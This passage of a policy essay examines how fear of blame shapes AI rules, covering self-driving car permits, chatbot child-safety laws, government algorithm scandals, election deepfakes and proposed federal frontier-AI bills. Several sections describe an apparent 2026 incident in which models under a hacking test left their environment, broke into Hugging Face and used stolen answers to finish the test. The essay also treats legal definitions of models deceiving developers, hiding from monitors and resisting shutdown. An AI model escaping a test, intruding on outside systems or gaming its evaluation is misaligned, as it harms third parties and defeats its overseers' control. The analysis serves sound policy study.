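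Even if the cars were safer on freeways too, the DMV could have had a reason to ban them. If a Waymo car had killed a road worker, the public would have known which agency issued the permit, but nobody will connect the DMV with crashes by people who drive themselves because of the ban. This difference in blame favours restriction, whereas before an accident it usually discourages legislators from imposing restrictions. In this case the DMV also had a safety reason for the ban, because it had evidence that Waymo's repairs hadn't worked.

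The 1991 telephone law and the DMV's permit system thus let officials act without new legislation and made particular officials responsible if they didn't. In the expected-blame model, existing power makes a rule easier to issue and raises *a*, the chance that the public holds an official responsible. No official supervised OpenAI's internal tests in this way.

### Chatbots and young people's deaths

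A companion chatbot is an AI system that people talk to as they might to a friend or partner. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the service Character.AI. His mother sued the company behind it that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Both companies disputed that they were to blame.

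Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. That was almost 20 months after Setzer's death, but less than 12 months after the lawsuit that made the death widely known and 48 days after the Raine lawsuit. New York had already passed a shorter rule as part of its budget in May.

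SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. Industry groups objected to earlier versions, and legislators dropped several provisions, including one against reward features that encourage compulsive use. Some child-safety groups then withdrew their support.

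On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other harms. The technology industry had campaigned hard against it. Newsom wrote that it might unintentionally ban minors from using such products altogether. Largely the same deaths prompted both bills, so they can't explain why only one became law. A more plausible explanation is that AB 1064 would have cost companies more and the industry resisted it more strongly. Newsom's objection may still have been sincere, since a company unsure of what it could foresee might well have blocked all minors.

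Few harms from technology move people as much as children's deaths do. At the Dublin conference where Simon MacDougall spoke, Gill Whitehead, a policy fellow at Oxford, said that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children". But Bracy reported that Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute warned that causes are hard to prove when the harm happens in private, one-to-one conversations. Young people who kill themselves have often been unhappy for other reasons, so a company can dispute its part in a death far more easily than Waymo can dispute that its car was in a construction zone.

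Congress has been slower than California. In August 2026 Steptoe listed two bills that would require chatbots to verify users' ages, and neither had passed either chamber. On 29 June the House passed a broad package on children's online safety that would require companies to tell minors when they are talking to an AI system.

### Harm by governments' own algorithms

When a government's own system does the harm, there is little doubt about whom to blame. From about 2013 the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to estimate which applications for childcare benefits were most likely to contain errors or fraud. The algorithm gave applicants without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores, and officials investigated the families with the highest scores. The authority applied the rules so harshly that a missing signature could cost a family a whole year's benefit. Tens of thousands of parents had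 to repay money they were entitled to, and some lost their homes.

A parliamentary inquiry published its findings on 17 December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned 29 days later. His party won the election in March 2021, and he remained prime minister until 2024. The government offered each affected family €30,000, and parliament wrote the compensation scheme into law in 2022. The data protection authority fined the tax authority under existing privacy law. At the end of 2022 the government opened a public register of its algorithms, but agencies had no legal duty to use it.

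None of these steps limited how officials could use algorithms in future. The binding rule that most directly addresses the cause is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which classes AI systems that decide who receives public benefits as high-risk. The European Commission would have proposed that law even without the Dutch scandal. The package that banned nudify apps in 2026 also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

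In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of Covid-19, and Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to turn teachers' predictions into grades. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results, and it lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had predicted. Able students at schools with weak records were among the worst affected. After four days of protest, the government went back to the teachers' predicted grades.

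On 26 August Boris Johnson told a school audience that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades. He was blaming a machine, as Lufthansa had done over its fares, but the algorithm had done what its designers intended. Ministers had asked Ofqual to keep grades in line with earlier years, and the algorithm did so by lowering teachers' generous predictions. Ofqual's chief had resigned the day before Johnson's remark, and the education department's most senior civil servant lost his job on the day of it, but the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, kept his post for another year. It is unknown whether voters accepted Johnson's explanation.

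The exam fiasco led to no law on government algorithms. The government published a standard in 2021 for describing its algorithms to the public and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, but as a policy that ministers can change without asking Parliament. In 2025 Parliament loosened the general rules on automated decisions. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, include opposition to another British algorithm, used to sort visa applications, among the incidents that drove shifts in AI policy. Officials simply stopped using that algorithm too, a few days before a court was due to hear a challenge to it.

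When a government system causes harm, the officials who run it can switch it off, pay compensation or resign. Demand for a rule then falls, and any rule would bind the same ministers who would have to propose it. When a private company causes the harm, legislators don't run the company, so a new rule is often the only remedy they can offer the victims. The Dutch and British governments may also have had an honest reason not to legislate, because general rules on automated decisions would have covered thousands of harmless systems.

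### Election advertising

The fake Biden call in January 2024 showed the country that people could use AI to mislead voters. Political ads made with AI raise the same problem, but Congress had not passed a law on them by the November 2026 midterms.

A bipartisan group of senators had already proposed banning AI fakes of federal candidates before the FCC issued its robocall ruling in 2024. In August 2026 Steptoe listed that bill and three newer ones on election content, and none had passed either chamber. The lead sponsors of all four were Democrats, while Republicans controlled both chambers. But party control is only part of the explanation, because Democrats controlled the Senate in 2024 and didn't pass the first bill either.

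Regulators had weaker existing powers over AI in elections than over phone calls. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, chose to explain how its old rule against impersonating candidates applies to AI rather than write a new one. The FCC proposed that broadcasters disclose AI in political ads, but it never adopted the rule. Many states have laws on election deepfakes, though a federal judge struck down two of California's in 2025, one because it violated freedom of speech. Few people defend pornographic images of a 14-year-old, but American courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind.

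The victims also differ. A candidate in a fake video can use campaign money to answer it, and many voters feel little sympathy for politicians. Voters whom the video deceives usually don't know it, and nobody can show that a particular ad decided an election. The legislators who vote on the rules are also candidates, and some would give up a tool that helps them win.

### Comparing the cases

The table lists the cases roughly from the fastest rule to the slowest, with judgements on the four factors that seem to matter most. The first two factors correspond to conditions that recurred in the disasters in other fields. The waiting time runs from the event to the date the rule was issued or passed, or the president or governor signed it.

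| Case | Time to binding rule | Sympathetic victim | Clear cause | Existing legal power | Weak opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | 6 days | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | 18 days | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cruise collision, 2023 | 22 days | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| South Korean deepfakes, 2024 | 29 days | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| EU ban on nudify tools, 2026 | About 6 months | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
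| Chatbots in California, 2025 | Under 12 months from the first lawsuit | Yes | Disputed | Little | Only after changes |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | About 19 months | Yes | Yes | Little | Mostly |
| Dutch childcare benefits | None on algorithms specifically | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| British exam grades, 2020 | None on algorithms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Election ads, 2026 | No federal law | Partly | Yes | Weak | No |

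The three fastest cases all relied on existing legal power, and two of them bound only one company. Legislatures can also be quick when they only need to extend an existing crime, as in South Korea. A sympathetic victim seems neither necessary nor sufficient for quick rules. Nobody was hurt in the incidents behind Waymo's freeway ban, and the Dutch parents found that sympathy was not enough. Victims probably matter most where officials lack the power to act and need a majority to get it.

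Ten cases can't show how much each factor matters. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover only some of the combinations. The factors also tend to occur together. Opposition to the TAKE IT DOWN Act was weak partly because the victims were sympathetic and partly because it required little of platforms, and these cases can't separate the two effects. As with the famous disasters, most of the cases are well known because something happened afterwards, and nobody has a list of the AI harms that led to no rule.

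The cases are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming one. Regulators can act without a death, as the DMV did when it barred Waymo from freeways over incidents that injured nobody. A visible event with a clear cause isn't always enough to bring rules, since Congress hasn't regulated AI-made election ads.

The waiting times depend on the start and end dates used. The DMV's rises from six days to 177 if counted from the incidents of 18 May, and the FCC's rises from 18 days to 84 if counted from its inquiry. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took 31 months if measured to the date when platforms had to comply. Counting from 18 May, the DMV took about as long to bar Waymo from the freeways as the EU took to ban nudify tools, even though the DMV already had the power to act and the EU had to change the law.

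## What kinds of rules does blame-driven politics produce?

Fear of blame is likely to affect what a rule contains as well as when officials adopt it. In the expected-blame model, an official slightly preferred a merely visible rule to an effective one.

### The forms that fear of blame predicts

Officials can expect the harshest blame if an event they have just lived through happens again. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a repeat is 0.1 and the public would hold the official responsible for it with a probability of 0.9. The chance of a new kind of accident is 0.3, but the probability of being held responsible for it is also only 0.3, because nobody had seen one before. If being held responsible for either would lose the official 100 points of support, the expected loss from each is 9 points. Halving the chance of either one reduces the expected loss by 4.5 points, but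 halving the chance of a new kind of accident prevents three times as many accidents. If the rule against a repeat is even slightly cheaper, a self-interested official will choose it. We should therefore expect narrow rules aimed at the last event, which also let the politicians who pass them say that they learned from it.

Officials can also write rules that let them blame someone else for the next failure. If a law makes companies write safety plans, legislators can blame a company for breaking its plan. If an independent auditor must check the plan, the agency in charge can blame the auditor. In a 1982 article on how legislators choose forms of regulation, the political scientist Morris Fiorina described delegation to agencies as partly a way of shifting responsibility. The agency then risks being blamed, unless it can shift responsibility to someone else.

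A voluntary scheme, such as the one in President Trump's June 2026 executive order, protects officials from blame by both worried voters and companies. It also protects companies that join, since they can point to their participation if something goes wrong. Officials are less protected if a company stays out and then causes harm, because people will ask why joining was optional.

Emergency powers place little burden on companies until somebody uses them, so they meet less resistance than everyday duties. They protect the legislators who create them from blame, even if nobody ever uses them. But they expose the officials who hold them to blame, because those officials will have to explain after a disaster why the powers went unused. We should therefore expect legislators to like emergency powers more than the officials who receive them do.

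These forms cover so many possible rules that finding one of them in a bill is weak evidence of blame avoidance. The theory more usefully predicts that legislators who fear blame will avoid a rule that covers dangers nobody has seen, puts immediate costs on people who know who imposed them, and leaves the legislators themselves responsible for making it work. Other causes can produce the predicted forms. Companies lobby for narrow rules, legislators may not know enough to write broad ones, and a careful legislator may start small on purpose. Drafters also copy laws from elsewhere to save work.

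### Dogs, climate change and company accounts

In May 1991 a pit bull terrier badly injured Rucksana Khan, a six-year-old girl in Bradford. Kenneth Baker, the British Home Secretary, introduced the Dangerous Dogs Bill, which went through the House of Commons in a single day and became law on 25 July. It banned the sale and breeding of pit bull terriers and Japanese tosas, and let owners keep the ones they had only under strict conditions. In June 2000 two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in Hamburg, and German governments also responded with rules on particular breeds. *Pavlovian Policy Responses to Media Feeding Frenzies?* (Lodge and Hood, 2002) compares the British and German responses. "Pavlovian" refers to the idea that governments react to headlines by reflex.

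Few people owned pit bulls and hardly anyone defended them, whereas a ban on alsatians would have angered many voters. The Act also made it an offence to own a dog of any breed that was dangerously out of control in a public place, but until 2014 that offence left out most attacks in private homes. The breed ban was hard to enforce, because Britain had no official standard for what a pit bull was, and owners and police argued over individual dogs in court. Baker could still show that he had dealt with the kind of dog in the news. Lobbying explains the law's form less well, since pit bull owners had little influence and the owners of other breeds did not need to campaign to be left out.

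Fear of blame can also produce very little policy when a harm, like climate change, has no single victim on a single day. In *Why Are Policy Innovations Rare and So Often Negative?* (2014), Michael Howlett argues that governments afraid of blame for costly policies that might fail tend to deny or play down the problem, or to adopt modest measures. AI poses dangers of both kinds. A break-in by a named company's models resembles a dog attack, while a gradual loss of human control over AI would be more like climate change. Some governments did act on climate change, which challenges Howlett's account. Britain's, for example, set a legally binding emissions target in 2008. But the target was for 2050, so most of the burden fell on later governments, and a supporter of the theory can claim this case as well. The theory needs a sharper test because it fits both action and inaction.

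The best-known criticism of laws written in a crisis is aimed at the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounting. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud on 25 June 2002. Congress passed the Act almost unanimously, and President George W. Bush signed it 35 days after WorldCom's admission. The Act required independent directors on the board committees that oversee audits, stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and banned most company loans to executives. It also made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts. This shifts responsibility to them, as the theory predicts, because their signatures show whom to blame.

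Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, argued that the research available at the time gave little support to the act's corporate governance mandates, and that Congress hardly looked at it. People who had wanted the mandates for years used the corporate scandals of the time to get them into law. She would have let companies choose whether to adopt them.

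Prentice and Spence (2007) replied in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* that the research supported the Act better than Romano allowed, and that many of its provisions had been debated for years. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the law professor John Coffee made a different objection. He argued that major reforms can pass only after a crash, because in calm years the financial industry is well organised and investors are not. This weakens the advice to wait for a calmer moment, though it doesn't justify bad provisions. Both sides accept that scandals help old proposals become law. Whether such a law works depends largely on whether the old proposal fits the new danger.

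### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Hugging Face breach gave Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran their best argument for the AI Kill Switch Act, but it did not prompt the text. The copy on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the sponsors also cited the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models on 12 June.

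The table applies the bill's main tests to the breach. The last column is a reading of the text, and a court might disagree.

| Test | What the bill requires | Would the breach have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the system | Computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices | Very probably |
| Availability | The company offers the system to others | Yes for GPT-5.6, no for the unreleased model |
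| Revenue | At least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year | Disputable |
| Setting | Outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" | Probably not |
| Kind of incident | Interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct, or loss of control | Probably, as loss of control |

The revenue test depends on what "such technology" means. If it means one particular system, a new model is exempt until the year after it has earned $500 million. GPT-5.6 earned nothing in 2025, so it would not have met the test in July 2026. If the phrase means all of a company's large systems combined, OpenAI would easily have met it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle this when updating the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology", which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after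 that.

The Secretary would have no such duty to update the definition of an incident, which contains the exclusion for testing. Although the breach began inside a test, a government lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left any such environment by the time they were inside Hugging Face's systems. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the models were still trying to complete the task they were given in the test. The bill therefore probably wouldn't have covered the breach, though the case is closer than the exclusion suggests.

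Where the bill does apply, a company must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July, so a report would have been due on 2 or 3 August, almost two weeks after the company had made the escape public. The reports would also be exempt from freedom of information laws. Congress would get a report only when the Secretary issued an emergency order.

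An ordinary violation could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that earns exactly $500 million a year from its system could owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days of defiance. The Secretary could issue such an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". Until then, the company must only keep the ability to stop its system, cut off users and shut the system down. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending.

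The bill's main duty would require little that the companies most likely to fall under it cannot already do, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed when they shut off models in June and July. The bill covers systems offered through a programming interface, a hosted service or "similar mechanism", so it largely excludes downloadable models, which are the hardest to shut down. This is close to the visible rule in the model, with a memorable name and a small burden. But the bill would also give the government a clear power to order a shutdown, which it now lacks.

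Legislators would be the people best protected from blame under this bill. After a disaster, they could say they had given the Department of Homeland Security the power to act, and the Secretary would have to explain any delay. Frazier complains that kill-switch proposals in general leave unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. This bill specifies who decides, but it is much vaguer about when a shutdown is justified, since "concealment" of a model's intentions counts as an incident and experts disagree about whether models have intentions.

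### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) shares some of these features, but it would have dealt with the Hugging Face breach much better. The text is stamped 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission. It applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the duties grow with the size of the company.

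| Developer | Threshold, over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained above 10²⁶ operations, at any time | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework and follow it; register; undergo a yearly audit |
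| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Critical safety incidents under the bill include "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. The bill exempts tests only in a separate category, for models that deceive their developers, and only if the tests are designed to bring out such behaviour. An incident report must also state whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of a model, so the bill covers models that outsiders cannot buy. OpenAI would very likely have had to report the breach by 21 or 22 July. The main doubt is whether the breach counts as loss of control, which the bill never defines.

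The bill's text seems to have become narrower after 21 July, whereas one would expect it to become broader if the sponsors were drafting it to fit the most recent event. In the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, an incident also included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". That phrase would easily have covered a failed test environment, but the July bill no longer contains it. There was a sensible reason to drop it, since people get round AI safeguards so often that the June wording could have overwhelmed officials with reports. Companies had the same reason to want it removed, and one can't tell from the two texts alone whose view prevailed.

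Under the bill, an outside auditor checks each year whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. For very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organisation" judges whether the framework is adequate, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a verifier estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $1 billion, so a model expected to bring $10 billion in benefits would pass. Many people would find that risk unacceptable, and the bill lets legislators avoid saying what level of risk they accept.

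The bill also makes a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless somebody proves by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, it might be hard to find firms willing to do the work, since one claim could exceed everything a firm owns. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its part in the Enron scandal. But full immunity also removes a strong reason to be careful.

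A verifier could still lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. Verifiers therefore have a reason to write down every weakness they can think of. Officials may end up with long reports in which the serious warnings are hard to find, although that is better than receiving no warnings.

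Much of the burden would be delayed. Large developers would have a year after the law passed to publish a framework, and very large ones would have a year after the government licensed the first suitable verifier. Hood's account of blame avoidance predicts such delays, but they also have a practical explanation, since the government cannot license verifiers before it has written rules for them.

The section on emergency orders is harder to attribute to the breach. The June draft's contents list has no such section, but two events came between that draft and the July bill: the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic on 12 June and the Hugging Face breach. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless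 the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders. The bill also makes this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds.

Most of these limits address complaints about the June letter, which the government neither published nor explained. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in its commentary on the June draft that using powers never designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company, was a serious problem that Congress should fix. If the section responds to a past event, that event is probably the government's own conduct. The section still has a gap, because a future Secretary could restrict a model by claiming a reason short of catastrophe, such as keeping hacking tools away from foreigners. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER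 Act Is Congress's Best* calls the emergency power unique to this bill, but the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, has one too.

### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and all three rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks from 1 January 2027. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first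 state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, which begin in 2028.

None of the three laws clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the laws define a critical safety incident in the same words and list four kinds. Three of the four require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

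Arnold and Llerena consider each part of that fourth definition. The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they used stolen answers to finish a test, or they may simply have used every means available without hiding anything. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. But a breach that injured nobody and did limited financial damage is weak evidence of a materially higher risk of mass death. An incident must meet every part of the definition, and a company often can't tell whether it does until it has investigated and found the information that reporting is supposed to produce.

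Even when the state laws require a report, it would tell officials little, because the laws ask for little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena also find it confusing that some of the laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn from companies' assessments of their internal models. They favour wider categories of reportable events, which they think companies could manage if each report takes little work.

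A duty to report only after people have been hurt could suit officials who fear blame. An official who receives a report of a near miss and does nothing will look very bad if a disaster follows, as American officials did once the public learned how long they had known about asbestos. Without a report, the official can say that nobody told them. But I know of no evidence that any state legislator reasoned this way, and companies had a simpler reason to want a narrow duty.

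The history of the New York law is better evidence of lobbying. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The technology industry opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum first fine to $1 million and brought the law closer to California's. No AI disaster happened in those six months, and the public had not become less worried about AI. The governor may have feared blame for driving companies away, but if so, companies had made that blame believable.

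In California, too, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, and Illinois then adopted one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a milder Virginia law on verification organisations, which imposes no requirements and tells officials to study whether such a scheme would work. A legislator can call such a law a first step, as Newsom could with his panel of experts.

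The three state laws share one definition, so they are not independent evidence of how frightened legislators act. One state's wording spread to the other two and then, modified, to Congress. The federal bill kept the four-category structure but dropped the injury test for stolen model weights and for loss of control. DLA Piper found that the June draft borrowed heavily from all three state laws, and IAPP's *A view from DC* said it was probably no coincidence that the draft appeared so soon after the Illinois legislature passed its bill. The draft had been under negotiation for months, so the Illinois vote may have affected its audit provisions and timing more than whether it was written at all.

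### Blame or something else?

Copying explains much of the wording, but someone still had to choose which features to copy. Four possible motives for those choices can be told apart, at least in principle, by what each would lead officials to do.

If lobbying shaped a rule, provisions in the drafts should change after meetings with those who objected to them. If legislators lacked knowledge, we should see them collect information and give somebody the power to revise the rule later. If they were soundly cautious, the rule's limits should have reasons that survive scrutiny, and sponsors should repair a limit once an event shows it was a mistake. If they were avoiding blame, the clearest sign should be who would have to explain the next failure. The effects of blame avoidance should also be strongest in the parts of a rule that voters notice, such as its title and fines, and weakest in the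 definitions.

| Feature | Explanation that fits best at present | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory kill switch | Blame avoidance | Proof that companies would have to build something new |
| Exclusion for structured testing | Sound caution | An early draft without it, followed by company objections |
| State reporting only after injury | Lobbying or copying | Notes showing that officials did not want reports of near misses |
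| Outside auditors and verifiers | Lack of knowledge, with some blame avoidance | Officials with enough experts who still refused to judge models themselves |
| Federal emergency orders | Learning from June 2026 | Drafts of the section written before 12 June |
| Override of state laws | Lobbying and conviction | Sponsors who had no interest in it until after the breach |
| Voluntary order of June 2026 | Blame avoidance and lobbying together | A move to compulsory testing once companies dropped their objections |

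There is a good reason to exclude testing, even though this exclusion looks worst after the breach. Developers look for dangerous behaviour by provoking it, and they would have a reason to look less hard if each instance they provoked counted as a legal incident. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar worry about laws that attach duties to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, since a company can then avoid the duties by assessing less. A better clause would exempt what a model does inside a test but still cover what it does to outsiders. The FRONTIER Act's narrower exception comes close to this.

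Auditing also has more than one explanation. Few people in government agencies can evaluate a frontier model, and a verifier with access to the company's records could learn much that officials would miss. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order extra assessments at any time, require a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent, and have officials review the framework rules every year. These provisions suggest the drafters wanted to learn. They also put a verifier, a developer and two Commerce officials in line for blame before any member of Congress.

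The bill lets officials raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them, which does not fit with learning. DeepSeek trained R1 cheaply, which is an argument for letting officials lower the computing threshold. The one-way rule protects smaller companies from being brought in later and assures the industry that the law won't be extended. Lobbying or a sincere wish to spare small companies explains the rule better than fear of blame does, because a legislator worried about the next accident would want to be able to widen the law.

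Blame avoidance explains the override of state laws least well. A member of Congress who wanted to avoid blame would leave the subject to the states, which could then be held responsible for any failure. Congress would take on that responsibility itself by forbidding states to impose new duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

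The negotiations support a different explanation. LawAI reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state laws, and that Trahan agreed after the announcement of Mythos showed her what such models could do. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in a statement published by Obernolte's office that he wanted uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork", which is a reasonable aim and also convenient for the industry.

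Groups on the other side pushed just as hard. In the week of the June draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation began an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state, according to Roll Call. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. The draft would have overridden state rules aimed at AI development in general. The July bill covers only catastrophic risk and leaves states free to protect children, enforce consumer law and decide how their own governments use AI. In a press release, Rep. Lori Trahan's office credited this change to criticism from Public Knowledge, a consumer group that now supports the bill. Her office had good reason to present the change as a response to critics, but the two texts do differ. Lobbying can widen the protection in a law as well as narrow it.

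The changes Trahan proposed in November would go further and keep any state law that protects people more than the federal one does. That would reduce Congress's exposure to blame, since states could fill the gaps. Trahan also proposed them just after Democrats had won both chambers, which is reason enough for a Democratic sponsor to ask for more.

The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest test of whether caution or blame avoidance is at work, because its sponsors now know about a gap they may not have noticed on 13 July. If they wanted the exclusion only to protect honest testing, they would be expected to narrow it to what happens inside the test, but if they mainly wanted a popular title, they have no need to, since few voters read definitions. Lieu and Moran probably had no time to narrow the exclusion before they introduced the bill, but it was still there when Lieu called in November for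 Congress to pass the bill.

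## Do the rules last after attention fades?

A rule can stay in law after officials stop enforcing it, or after it stops changing what people do even though officials still enforce it. Britain's 1991 ban on pit bull terriers is still law 35 years later, but it has not clearly made dog attacks rarer. The ban was hard to enforce, and people who wanted a powerful dog could buy a type that was not on the list. After a series of deaths, the government added one such type, the American XL bully, in 2023.

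### Why some laws outlive the alarm

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argued that passing a reform settles less than its supporters think, because opponents can try to undo it every year. In his account, a reform survives if it creates groups that would lose something from its removal. The US Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended federal control of fares and routes. Congress also closed the agency that had set them, which left nobody responsible for bringing controls back. Airlines then spent heavily on hub airport networks, and new low-fare airlines depended on the freedom to set prices. Passengers have complained about delays ever since, but Congress has never restored control of fares.

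Patashnik contrasts this with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which cut tax rates and closed many tax breaks. Most taxpayers gained a little from a simpler system, but no group had enough at stake to defend it. Within seven years Congress had raised the top rate from 28 to 39.6 per cent, and it kept adding new tax breaks.

John Coffee argued that major financial reforms can pass only after a crash, and that the rules then loosen as markets recover and investors' anger fades. He called this cycle the "regulatory sine curve". In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which subjected banks with more than $50 billion in assets to stricter supervision. In 2018 it raised the threshold for automatic coverage to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that looser standards had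 hampered its supervision, although the bank had also managed its risks badly and might have failed anyway.

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued almost the opposite in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He thought government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its former size, an effect he compared to a ratchet. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce during the First World War. President Roosevelt used it in peacetime, in March 1933, to close every bank in the country. In the 1970s government lawyers cited it to defend a tax on imports. Congress confined the Act to wartime in 1977, but it passed another law that gave presidents similar powers in peacetime emergencies. Some powers do disappear, as when the government dropped most of its Second World War price controls by the end of 1946.

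Coffee's and Higgs's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of rules. Coffee wrote about duties that cost an organised industry money, while Higgs wrote mainly about powers that officials hold and have reasons to keep. This suggests that AI companies' duties will weaken over time while emergency powers over AI remain.

Rules that last can also do harm. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models governments that adopt AI to make administrative decisions and then lose office. Their successors inherit the system, along with the rules and records that make its decisions checkable. A successor with bad intentions can study those checks and learn which decisions will pass them. Adopting the system under temporary pressure can therefore leave a lasting weakness, because later governments find the new routines hard to unwind. This result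 comes from a model rather than from cases, and it concerns AI used inside government, not rules for AI companies. But the same concern applies to a power to shut down AI models, which a future president could use against a company that had displeased him.

### The Biden order and the companies' promises

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the main American rule to result from the attention that followed ChatGPT. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. His Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make such reporting routine but did not finish it before he left office.

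Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, without needing a vote in Congress. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that his administration called the testing requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". The order ended because the president changed, and there is little sign that people had lost interest in AI.

Trump's order of June 2026 partly restored the Biden order he had revoked. It invites companies to take part instead of requiring them to report, and it omits Biden's provisions on civil rights and discrimination, so PPC Land goes too far in calling it a full circle. But the idea that the government should examine powerful models before release survived the 17 months without an order. Specialists in and out of government had kept working on it, so officials could return to it quickly after Mythos.

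The body that the Biden administration set up to test AI models, now called CAISI, also survived. In May 2026 the Trump administration announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess their models before release.

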